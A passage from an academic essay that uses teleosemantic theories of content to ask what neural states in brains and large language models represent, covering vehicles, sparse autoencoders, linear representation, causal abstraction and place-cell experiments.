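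Shea relies on this feedback directly. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists three processes that can give a system functions on Shea's account: natural selection, contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the behaviour that produces it. In the sweetener example, finding a sweet drop strengthened the monkey's tendency to reach right, so L represents that there is a sweet drop on the right. The pattern on the retina came before both the rewarded reaches and the reaches that found an empty cup, but only the rewarded reaches strengthened the tendency.

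Shea's account has more trouble with habits that an animal has not yet practised. Suppose a second monkey learns to reach right by watching the first. On Millikan's account, its habit has a derived function immediately, provided that its ability to copy others evolved because copying was useful. On Shea's account, feedback has not yet given the habit a function, so it has none until the monkey itself succeeds, unless we appeal to evolution. Shea can make that appeal, because natural selection is one of his three processes, but his account then differs much less from Millikan's.

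### A copy without a history

All these answers make content depend on history. Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact copy of him from the surrounding matter. The copy, known as Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did and greets his friends. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so theories that require one imply that he has no beliefs or desires when he first appears. They also imply that L would represent nothing in a newly formed copy of the trained monkey, even though the copy would reach right whenever the lamp came on.

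Many defenders of these theories reply that they only want to explain representation in real creatures. Papineau compares Swampman to an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition. Being able to imagine such a liquid does not show that water isn't H₂O.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, objects that evolution must have produced real cases of the same kind. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state that occurs when a certain thing is nearby and causes a useful response. Its offspring inherit the state and the response. On a history-based theory, the state has a content in the offspring but not in the parent, although they behave identically. Peters adds that the same argument applies to one individual before and after learning.

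The argument is more convincing for mutations than for learning. A mutation can produce a reliable response all at once, but a monkey that has not yet learned about the lamp reaches right only some of the time. Feedback makes its response reliable, so by the time the monkey resembles a trained animal, it has the history that the theory requires.

According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings and feedback begins to stabilise what he does. The monkey copy's first successful reach is a coincidence. If later rewards keep the habit from fading, the copy reaches right partly because doing so has worked, and L begins to acquire a function.

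This view seems right about what content explains. We mention the content of L to explain why the trained monkey's reaches tend to find food, and that explanation refers to earlier reaches that found food in the same place. The new copy has no earlier reaches to refer to. The drawback is that nobody could tell by examining the two monkeys that only one has representations.

Some philosophers avoid this result by defining functions without history. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, discusses two such theories. Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation, so that a state represents something if a system would correct the state when it failed to correspond to that thing. Bence Nanay derives them from what would contribute to an organism's fitness. Both theories depend on what a system is disposed to do, and Hundertmark argues that this creates a dilemma.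 If those dispositions are assessed in the system's actual circumstances, a visual state could lose its content when someone is blindfolded, because the visual system could no longer correct the state. If they are assessed only in standard conditions, a defender has to explain which conditions are standard, and the most plausible explanation reintroduces history by appealing to design or past selection.

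### Resemblance and its uses

Another way to avoid relying on history would be to let structure determine what a state represents. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells that respond to adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. Perhaps the cells represent a maze simply because they share its structure.

However, shared structure is too easy to find. Any five neurons can be paired with any five towns, in any order. If we call two towns "linked" whenever their paired neurons are connected, the links between the towns have exactly the same structure as the connections between the neurons. This works for all 120 possible pairings. The mathematician Max Newman raised a worry of this kind in 1928.

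Allowing only natural relations, such as being next to each other, helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose four place cells stand for the corners of a square room, and each cell has strong connections to two of the others. We can still match the cells to the corners in eight ways that pair connected cells with adjacent corners, because we can rotate or flip the square. Millikan makes the general point against Cummins that someone or something has to specify the objects in each structure, the relations that matter, and often some of the pairings before we can say that one structure mirrors another.

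Most defenders of structural representation require the system to exploit the correspondence between its internal structure and the external one. Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. In an example of Shea's, slight differences in the colour of neurons might mirror some relation in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the two structures match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog do anything.

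Some models of route planning in the hippocampus meet both conditions. In these models, place cells become active while the rat is not moving through the maze, and activity spreading through their connections identifies the shortest route to a goal. The route leads to food only if each cell corresponds to the right place, so the rat's success explains why only one of the eight ways of matching cells to corners is correct.

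Structural correspondence thus supplements the accounts based on function but cannot replace them. We need to know what counts as success before we can say which correspondence a system exploits, and for a learned map, feedback is the obvious source of that standard. Structure helps to explain how a rat can find a new route, but it adds very little to the explanation of why the monkey reaches right.

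### Learning by gradient descent

Engineers usually train artificial neural networks by gradient descent. They choose a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's output is on an example. They then calculate how the loss would change if each connection became slightly stronger, and adjust every connection a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new strength = old strength − (step size × slope of the loss).

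A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and "Warsaw" is one token. The loss on that token is about 1.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.22 if the model gave it 0.8.

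Gradient descent is less clearly a stabilising process in Shea's sense than the monkey's learning is. The monkey reached right, found food, and became more likely to reach right again. Gradient descent calculates which changes would help before the network has tried them. A critic could say that the resulting connections exist because of what a formula predicted they would do, rather than because of anything they did.

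But the formula uses the network's actual performance on actual examples. It also strengthens outputs that are already good. In a standard model, the push towards "Warsaw" is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so the push is a quarter as strong at 0.8 as at 0.2 but still present. A pattern of connections that helps the network predict text tends to survive training because changing it would increase the loss. This resembles differential retention, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Justin Garson counts as a kind of selection even when nothing copies itself.

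Lowering a loss therefore seems to be a stabilising process, though it does not give every part of a network a function. Some connections may stay close to their random initial values because they make no difference to the loss. For the others, we still have to ask which outcome training stabilised.

### Text or world

Bender and Koller (2020) used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text has no access to what the text means. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then impersonates one of them. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word to one.

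On a theory based on functions, we should ask what the training feedback depended on, because lack of contact is not decisive in itself. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it, so most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if a model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the next token. Training on prediction would reward "Warsaw" whether or not the capital had moved, since the loss depends on the text and not on Poland. For the model as a whole, the next token plays the role that the raisin plays for the monkey.

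Williams leaves open whether everything inside such a model is about text. A model might first represent the real relations between countries and capitals, then use those representations to predict what people will write. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and then change the answer. Or it might rely directly on which names tend to occur together, which could serve the same overall task.

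Similarity of structure cannot show which structure a model exploits. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the relations between a language model's internal patterns for colour words partly match the relations between the colours themselves. Williams points out that the way people use colour words may have a similar structure. If the model exploits only the structure of the language, the match with the colours is a side effect.

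Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two possibilities, using cases where text and world differ. For example, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". A researcher could adjust a model's internal geometry to match either the real capitals or the statistics of the words, and see which change improves its predictions more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did something similar with the locations of cities, but they altered only the match with real geography. They also judged the answers by whether they were true, although their models had learned only to predict text.

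Many models are trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the language model. Williams argues that this can give a model the task of producing true answers, because people often reject an answer for being false. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, their paper on how a language model's internal states could be connected to things in the world.

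Whether feedback gives a model the task of telling the truth depends on how well the people who judge its answers can recognise the truth. If they had not heard about Kraków either, they would still prefer "Warsaw". Their judgements depend on the facts when they know or check them, but otherwise they reward answers that merely seem true. So their feedback may give a model the task of telling the truth about some subjects and only of sounding right about others.

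In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) doubts that the later training matters much to meaning. He argues that it mainly controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations, and notes that earlier models without it had similar abilities. If content depends on history, however, a state can acquire a new target without changing physically. The same internal pattern might first help a model predict what people write and later help it give correct answers. Anyone who finds this implausible has the same reason to object to what theories that tie content to history imply about Swampman.

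Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, separates the dispute about content from the question of whether a model can correct its mistakes. Even if a language model's internal states refer to Poland and its capital, the model may still be unable to detect and repair a new mistake about them. A model can benefit from the fact-checking done by the people who wrote its training text, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. But once training ends, a change in the facts cannot affect the model's output without a live connection, such as a search tool or a sensor.

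Reynolds considers a report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A laboratory can produce this sentence with a calibrated instrument, and a language model can produce it because such numbers are common in reports of that kind. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to find out if it is wrong. Reynolds predicts that different additions to a model will help with different tasks. For example, search should help when a model lacks access to the relevant records, while feedback from human preferences should improve how well it converses before it improves its accuracy.

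Reynolds does not offer a theory of content, so none of this shows whether a model's target is text or the world. But it shows why the answer may matter less in practice than people expect. If Poland changed its capital and nothing could inform the models, one that represents Poland and one that represents only sentences about Poland would both still answer "Warsaw".

### Do models converge on reality?

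Huh and colleagues go much further, suggesting that large models are converging on the structure of a single reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory of Ideas, and connect it to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world.

The evidence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. A model f turns each input into a list of numbers, and a function called a kernel, K_f, scores how similar the lists for two inputs are. Suppose one model gives cats and dogs a similarity of 0.9, cats and cars 0.2, and dogs and cars 0.3, and another gives the same pairs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The models are closely aligned, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. The same comparison works between an image model and a text model if each picture has a caption.

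The spurious matches that Gröger and colleagues corrected for become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. If each comparison independently had a 1% chance of producing a spurious match, the chance of at least one would be about 10% with ten comparisons and 63% with a hundred. Gröger and colleagues called their conclusion Aristotelian because the local similarities that survived the correction suggested that models share structure relevant to their tasks rather than a picture of reality as a whole.

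Landau and Keren's objection would apply even if all the alignment were real. If two models both respond to horses on dark nights as they respond to cows, they could be making the same mistake, so their perfect agreement doesn't solve the disjunction problem, and neither does adding a third model that agrees with them.

Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can be read more modestly, as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Alignment would be better evidence for this claim than for the stronger one, because the modest claim does not require any particular state to be about any particular thing. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to explain what function the shared structures serve. Landau and Keren also question whether it makes sense to ask what a model represents apart from any task.

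Training from human feedback illustrates their doubt. If Schüle is right that this training barely alters a model's internal patterns, those patterns should align almost perfectly before and after it. But if Williams is right that the training changes the model's task from predicting text to giving true answers, measuring the alignment would not reveal that change.

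## What counts as the vehicle in a learned encoding

If further training can change an internal pattern's target without changing the pattern, we must be able to identify the pattern without mentioning what it is about. Shea calls this requirement vehicle realism and applies it to representations in general. Someone who knows no Swedish can find every occurrence of the word "barn" in a Swedish book. Similarly, a researcher should be able to recognize a recurring vehicle before she knows its content.

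### What vehicle realism explains

Shea argues that real vehicles explain things we could not explain if talk of content were only a useful summary of behaviour. Two calculators may give the same answer to every multiplication, although one adds repeatedly and the other looks up each answer in a stored table. These are different algorithms because the calculators go through different internal states. Without vehicles, there would be no fact about which algorithm each calculator was running.

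Vehicle realism also predicts that errors spread from earlier steps to later ones, as in the example of the moving surface. It also explains why abilities often come and go piecemeal. An animal exploring a new area usually learns about one place at a time, as we would expect if it gains a separate vehicle for each place.

A vehicle's content depends on the system that processes it. "Barn" means "child" in Swedish, so the same marks have different contents in Swedish and English. Shea says the Swedish and English words belong to different syntactic types, meaning types of vehicle that a system processes in the same way. He thinks the same is true in brains, where a pattern of firing may represent a location when the brain's processing is set up for one task and an event in the animal's past when it is set up for another. Vehicles can also be dynamic. In a case Shea imagines, walking depends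 on two rhythmic loops, one through each leg, and the difference in timing between them is an instruction to speed up or slow down.

### Units, directions and regions

Researchers who study trained networks usually call the things they look for "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a unit, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve. The part is a vehicle and the property is a content, so the question "which features does this model have?" can be about either one.

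The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single unit. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units encoded properties such as redness or vertical edges, but in larger models, individual units often don't correspond to single properties.

Another candidate for the vehicle is a direction in a layer's activation space, which has one axis for each unit's activity. The state of a layer with two units is a point on a plane, and the state of a layer with a thousand units is a point in a space with a thousand axes. We measure a state along a direction by taking a weighted sum of the units' activities.

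A layer can use directions to encode more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units encode three features, each with strength 1 when present, using directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, measuring the state along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later step that turns negative numbers into 0 leaves only the first. If the first two are present, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are still detectable. If all three are present, they cancel out and the state is 0. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

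A vehicle could also be a region of activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, attribute this suggestion to an earlier paper by Shea, in which vehicles are something like sets of points in the space of a group of neurons. Regions need not line up with directions. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in layers, like an onion. A vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its length encoded the symbol's position in the sequence.

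### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find directions without deciding in advance what the directions should encode. They run the original model on many inputs and record the state h of one layer each time. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then uses f to produce an approximation of the original state, ĥ:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

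ĥ = Vf + c

The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second, whose weight λ the researchers choose, penalises large entries in f, so that most entries are 0 for any given input. Researchers usually fix the lengths of V's columns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and enlarging the columns. Each entry in f corresponds to one column of V, which is a direction in the original layer's activation space. Researchers then look at the inputs that make an entry large and label the entry accordingly, for example "the Golden Gate Bridge".

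The original model never computes f, so a direction that an autoencoder finds is only a candidate for a vehicle. Depending on the settings experimenters choose, an autoencoder may also find one general feature or split it into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to decide between the results. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only if we assume every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal. Similarly, the parts of a network that matter may depend on whether we want to control it, predict it or detect deception.

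This is compatible with vehicle realism if the narrower features are parts of the general one, as cells are parts of organs. But if two decompositions imply different steps from input to output, they describe different algorithms, and Shea's first argument requires that there be a fact about which one the network uses.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in directions, or in flat subspaces made up of several directions. A well-known illustration comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use for words. The vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "king" plus a vector for the change from male to female. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers one way to formalise the hypothesis. If a state h encodes n concepts,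 and the vector for the i-th concept is cᵢ, then

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model represents features linearly, as in this sum, from the claim that later processing can access them linearly. The example of three features on two units shows why the two claims differ. The state is a sum of vectors, but the three vectors add up to 0. Any weighted sum of the units' activities that gives 1 for the first feature must therefore give values for the other two that add up to −1, so no linear readout can respond to one feature and ignore both of the others. Setting negative values to 0 solves this when only one feature is present, but that step is not linear.

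The strongest form of the hypothesis, that all features are separate directions that work the same way everywhere, is unlikely to be true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but adds that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model encoded a causally relevant variable non-linearly, but they mention features that need more than one dimension. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims of linear encoding are well defined only for a particular model, location in that model, definition of the feature and set of test data. So it makes more sense to ask whether a given model encodes, say, grammatical number linearly in a given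 layer than to ask whether the hypothesis is true.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer has two units. The first unit's value, h₁, measures the evidence that a picture shows a cow, and the second unit's value, h₂, measures the evidence that it shows a horse. The next layer computes

y = 2h₁ − h₂,

which measures how strongly the network favours "cow". If h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, then y is 5.

Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, so that the units have the values

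h₁′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

h₂′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2.

For the same picture, these are 2/√2 and 4/√2. To undo the rotation, we change the next layer's weights from 2 and −1 to 3/√2 and 1/√2. The output is then

(3/√2 × 2/√2) + (1/√2 × 4/√2) = 3 + 2 = 5,

as before, and the two networks give the same output for every other picture too. But neither unit in the second network measures the evidence for a cow. One measures the difference between the two kinds of evidence and the other measures their sum. The evidence for a cow is still there along the diagonal, because (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2 equals h₁. The original units therefore had no special status.

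We could also double h₁ and halve its weight without affecting the output. Unlike a rotation, this changes the distances between states and the angles between directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. One version might allow representations to differ only by a rotation, while another might also allow stretching.

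The symmetry breaks if the network applies ReLU to each unit before the next layer reads it. Suppose h₁ is 3 and h₂ is −1, meaning that there is evidence against a horse. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the original network's output is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6. In the rotated network, the units have the values 4/√2 and 2/√2. Both are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the output is

(3/√2 × 4/√2) + (1/√2 × 2/√2) = 6 + 1 = 7.

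Changing the next layer's weights would not repair this, because the original network changes its behaviour where h₁ or h₂ crosses 0, whereas the rotated one does so where h₁ equals h₂ or −h₂. We can still swap the two units, or double one and halve its weight in the next layer, but we can no longer rotate them freely.

The individual units matter here because the next operation treats each of them separately. Each unit still may not have a neat content of its own, since a network can spread what it encodes over many units even when it applies ReLU to each one.

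### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a way to identify vehicles by the effects of changing them. A researcher hypothesizes which algorithm a network uses, matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's state, and tests whether changing the variable and changing the matching state have corresponding effects.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the relation within each pair is the same. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. A simple algorithm uses three variables:

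- B₁: whether the shapes match
- B₂: whether the faces have the same expression
- C: whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Suppose a network outputs "yes" for a picture of two diamonds and two smiling faces. The researcher also runs it on a picture in which one face smiles and the other frowns. She has matched part of the network's state to B₂. She replaces that part's value in the first run with its value from the second, and lets the network finish. Making the same change to the algorithm sets B₂ to "different" and C to "no". If the network also outputs "no", and its outputs match the algorithm's for other combinations of pictures, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

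Geiger and other colleagues had earlier applied this method to a network trained on this kind of task. No grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, but they found a match when they rotated a layer's activation space. Their technique, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation.

The 2025 paper adopts three criteria for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. B₂ meets all three. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to "different", B₂ is wrong, and if B₁ is right, the final answer is wrong too. A trained network can make a similar mistake without any intervention. Suppose a certain smile and frown put the network in the state that normally goes with matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer. It seems natural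 to say that the state misrepresents the faces as having the same expression.

However, the simple algorithm does not fit this network perfectly. A more complicated algorithm, with a variable that means "the faces match, or they are this particular smile and frown", fits better. On that description, the state does not misrepresent anything. This is the disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of correlations. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the first algorithm because it is simpler, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason seems better, because it is a fact about the system. But that fact comes from the feedback that shaped the network, so causal abstraction does not supply the standard of error by itself.

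### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Ma and Kanai answered Putnam's argument by requiring a mapping to fit what a system would do under interventions, as well as what it actually does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this requirement excludes very little if the mapping can be as complex as we like. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states in every layer, that for each possible output every layer has a state that would produce it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

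The result is less surprising given that a very complex map can work like a lookup table. Because each input leaves its own state, the map can pair every combination of states with a new state that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires. The algorithm is then in the map, so we have learned little about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. With non-linear maps, a simple algorithm for this task matched language models perfectly even when the models' connections still had random initial values. It also matched small models that had finished training but could not do the task.

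An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In one of the larger models, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and their success roughly followed the model's progress at the task. Sutter and colleagues see why this might favour the linear hypothesis, but say they cannot turn the intuition into a proper justification. If we restrict the maps because we believe networks encode information linearly, we cannot use the results as independent evidence that they do.

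Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added unit whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it has no effect on the model. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Its value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", which makes the model favour "is". We treat the diagonal between the unit and this direction as a single variable, and copy its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The unit's value differs by 2 between the sentences, and the copy splits this difference equally, raising both the unit and the verb direction by 1. The verb direction therefore goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model favours "are". The model seems to use gender to choose between singular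 and plural verbs, although it does not.

*Parasite Features* reports a similar case in a real model doing two-digit addition. A linear map seemed to find a variable for carrying the one, but removing the part of the state that the map used barely affected the model's accuracy. Even a perfect match may not show where the vehicle is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions isn't enough to establish where the network represents each variable.

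Geiger and colleagues reply to the 2025 result by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because each map gives us a way to control the network. But they think few of these algorithms explain much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases, for example if we replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. An algorithm is more likely to do this if its vehicles are native to how the network works. The 2025 experiments give this reply some support, because the match broke down when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the sentences used to train the map.

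Generalisation is a better test than linearity, but it would not exclude the gender unit, because the misleading map would work on new sentences with new nouns as long as the unit kept registering the subject's gender. We know the unit is not a vehicle because nothing in the model reads it.

### Representation as what can be recovered

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define representation by what a readout procedure can recover from a state, whatever caused the state. If π is the procedure, then

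h represents s if and only if π(h) = s.

On this definition, many states can represent the same thing, and together they form a region of activation space. To see how large these regions are, Onoo and colleagues recorded a network's response to a picture, added noise to it, and searched for the picture whose response best matched the noisy one. In the lower and middle layers of one image classifier, the picture they found closely resembled the original, even when the noisy response was very different from the original response. This suggests that the exact point in activation space often matters little, which is a reason to consider regions as vehicles.

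A state misrepresents when the readout differs from the true answer, provided that the system gets at least two different answers right in other cases. For example, suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. Here π is her own report, and the state in her visual cortex represents a snake because she reports one.

The example works because the readout is part of the person's own behaviour. In the noise experiments, the readout was a search that the researchers ran, and nothing in the network performs it. If any readout procedure counts, the gender unit represents gender because we can recover gender from it. The definition then specifies what information a state preserves, but not what the state represents within the system.

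### Vehicles before readers

A researcher can describe units, directions and regions without knowing what reads them, but she needs to know this to tell which are vehicles. If a model had two units with the same activity on every input, and one affected the model's choice of pronouns while the other had no outgoing connections, no record of their activity would distinguish them.

This does not threaten vehicle realism, because we can describe the first unit's connections, and what later layers do with its activity, without saying that the unit represents gender. A vehicle also need not have a single consumer, since Shea allows many processes to use the same vehicle.

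Shea accepts that whether an internal state counts as a vehicle also depends partly on the task the system performs in its surroundings. What counts as one vehicle for one task may count as many for another. So someone who knew every connection in a network, but not what training had rewarded it for doing, could still miscount its vehicles.

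## Tests of use in the brain

Neuroscientists cannot trace every connection in a brain as engineers can in an artificial network, so they must infer what a pattern of activity does from recordings and a few interventions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representations. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or have a format the system could use. At Level 3, the state must affect later processing or behaviour.

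Information can be in an easily extracted format without being relevant to a task, and vice versa. Information about the texture of a maze's walls may be easy to extract from a rat's brain but useless for finding food, unless the rat is looking for a wall to climb. The signals that leave the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them extensively before a simple mechanism could extract it. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits different research.

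### An electrical outlet that looks like a face

The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds strongly to faces. People often see faces in electrical outlets, so suppose, as a simplification, that outlets and faces cause exactly the same activity there.

At Level 1, the activity represents "a face or something that looks like one", which is true of the outlet, so there is no error. This is the disjunction problem again. At Level 2, a researcher can suppose that the area helps people identify other humans, in which case an outlet that activates it causes an error. She can also find errors by assuming a particular format. Even if faces and outlets cause slightly different activity, a simple decoder may be unable to separate them, and the outlets it classifies as faces are its mistakes. At Level 3, errors depend on what the activity did. If it made someone report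 seeing a face, it misrepresented the outlet and the mistake affected that person's behaviour.

Level 3 also allows for misuse of information. Someone who puts on prism glasses that reverse left and right will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup. Her visual system carries as much information about the cup as before, so at Level 1 we have no reason to call anything an error. At Level 3, we can say that her brain uses this information wrongly to control her arm.

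What counts as an error at Level 2 depends on the researcher's hypothesis about the task, and Baker and colleagues accept that nothing at that level can settle a disagreement about that hypothesis. The difficulty remains at Level 3. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving things and helps to control how the frog catches prey. They still disagree about whether its activity represents food or small moving objects. An intervention can show that a frog uses a state, but we also need to know the state's function to say what the state should match.

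### From a correlation to a code

Suppose a researcher shows an animal bars at different angles and records a neuron in its visual cortex. The neuron fires 40 times a second when the bar is vertical, 20 times when it tilts by 30 degrees and 5 times when it is horizontal. A graph of the firing rate against the angle is called a tuning curve, and the researcher may conclude from it that the neuron encodes orientation.

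But the curve only describes how the neuron responds when the angle changes and everything else stays the same. If a longer, tilted bar also made the neuron fire 40 times a second, a cell that received only this neuron's signals could not distinguish between the two bars. Most neurons respond to several properties at once. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, gives the example of neurons in the middle temporal area, which respond to a moving object's speed, size and position as well as its direction.

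More elaborate studies also infer a code from a correlation. In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) recorded place cells while rats travelled to a goal in a maze. The cells' activity depended on the rat's direction as well as its location, and each cell's preferred directions converged on a point. These points were spread around the maze but centred near the goal, and they moved when the goal moved. Ormond and O'Keefe called the combined activity a strong navigational signal. The recordings alone do not show that rats steer by this signal, though it would certainly be useful to them.

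Researchers who work with brain scans often use a decoder instead of a tuning curve. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. A researcher scans people while they look at pictures of faces and houses, then trains a decoder to tell from the scans which kind they saw. A linear decoder multiplies each voxel's value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the decoder does well on new scans, she may say that the scanned region represents the difference between faces and houses.

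### Whose decoder is it?

In 2019, Romain Brette, and separately Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein, criticised this kind of inference. The decoder belongs to the experimenter, not the brain. She sets its weights using a list of which picture the person saw on each trial. The brain has no such list, and none of its neurons receives voxel values as input.

A decoder can give brain activity a new consumer. Baker and colleagues mention a login system that recognises people by electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The system treats the activity as a signature, regardless of its role in the person's brain. Its success shows that the activity differs between people, but not that anyone's brain uses it to represent who they are.

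Neuroscientists reply, with good reason, that a linear decoder does roughly what a single neuron could do. Suppose neurons A and B both fire more when an animal is alert. On three occasions with a face in view, A and B fire 4 and 2 times, 8 and 6 times, and 12 and 10 times. On three occasions with a house in view, they fire 2 and 4 times, 6 and 8 times, and 10 and 12 times. No threshold on A alone, or on B alone, sorts more than four of the six occasions correctly. But A's count minus B's is always 2 for a face and −2 for a house. A linear decoder can detect this difference, and so could a third neuron that A excited and B inhibited equally strongly.

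The decoder's success therefore shows that one further neuron could extract the information in a single step, but not that any neuron does. Most neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others, so there may be no cell that receives signals from both A and B. A decoder that can combine any units is too powerful in this respect.

In another respect, linear decoding is too weak, because single neurons can perform some non-linear operations and the brain can process a signal in many stages. The visual system eventually works out from the retina's signals which object is in view, although a linear decoder cannot. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. A decoder may also fail on a brain scan because the information is there but too localised or too brief for the scanner to detect.

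The reply works if the claim is that the brain could use a pattern. Researchers usually have to change the pattern to find out whether the brain does use it, and some information they can decode has no effect on behaviour.

### Switching on place cells

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested whether mice use the activity of place cells. Each mouse ran along a two-metre virtual track while a clamp held its head still. To get sugar water, it had to wait for three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. The trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end. Trained mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

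The mice's neurons contained two added proteins, one that glowed when the cell was active and one that let a laser activate the cell. In each session, Robinson and colleagues recorded about 600 neurons in the hippocampus and found that about 140 were place cells for the track. They then targeted either the cells that fired in the reward zone or the cells that fired near the start, and stimulated them for one second whenever the mouse passed a point in the middle of the track. On average, only about 14 of the targeted cells responded.

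| Cells activated | Sessions | Mice | Change in licking at the stimulation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | 12 | 8 | Increased |
| Start-zone place cells | 9 | 7 | No increase |
| Neurons that were not place cells | 10 | 6 | No increase |
| None | 12 | 9 | No increase |

Activating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick before they reached the reward zone. General excitement in the hippocampus cannot explain this, because the laser activated more neurons in sessions with other kinds of cells than in sessions with place cells. The number of reward-zone cells that responded accounted for about a third of the variation in how much licking increased, but the total number of stimulated neurons across all sessions did not predict the increase.

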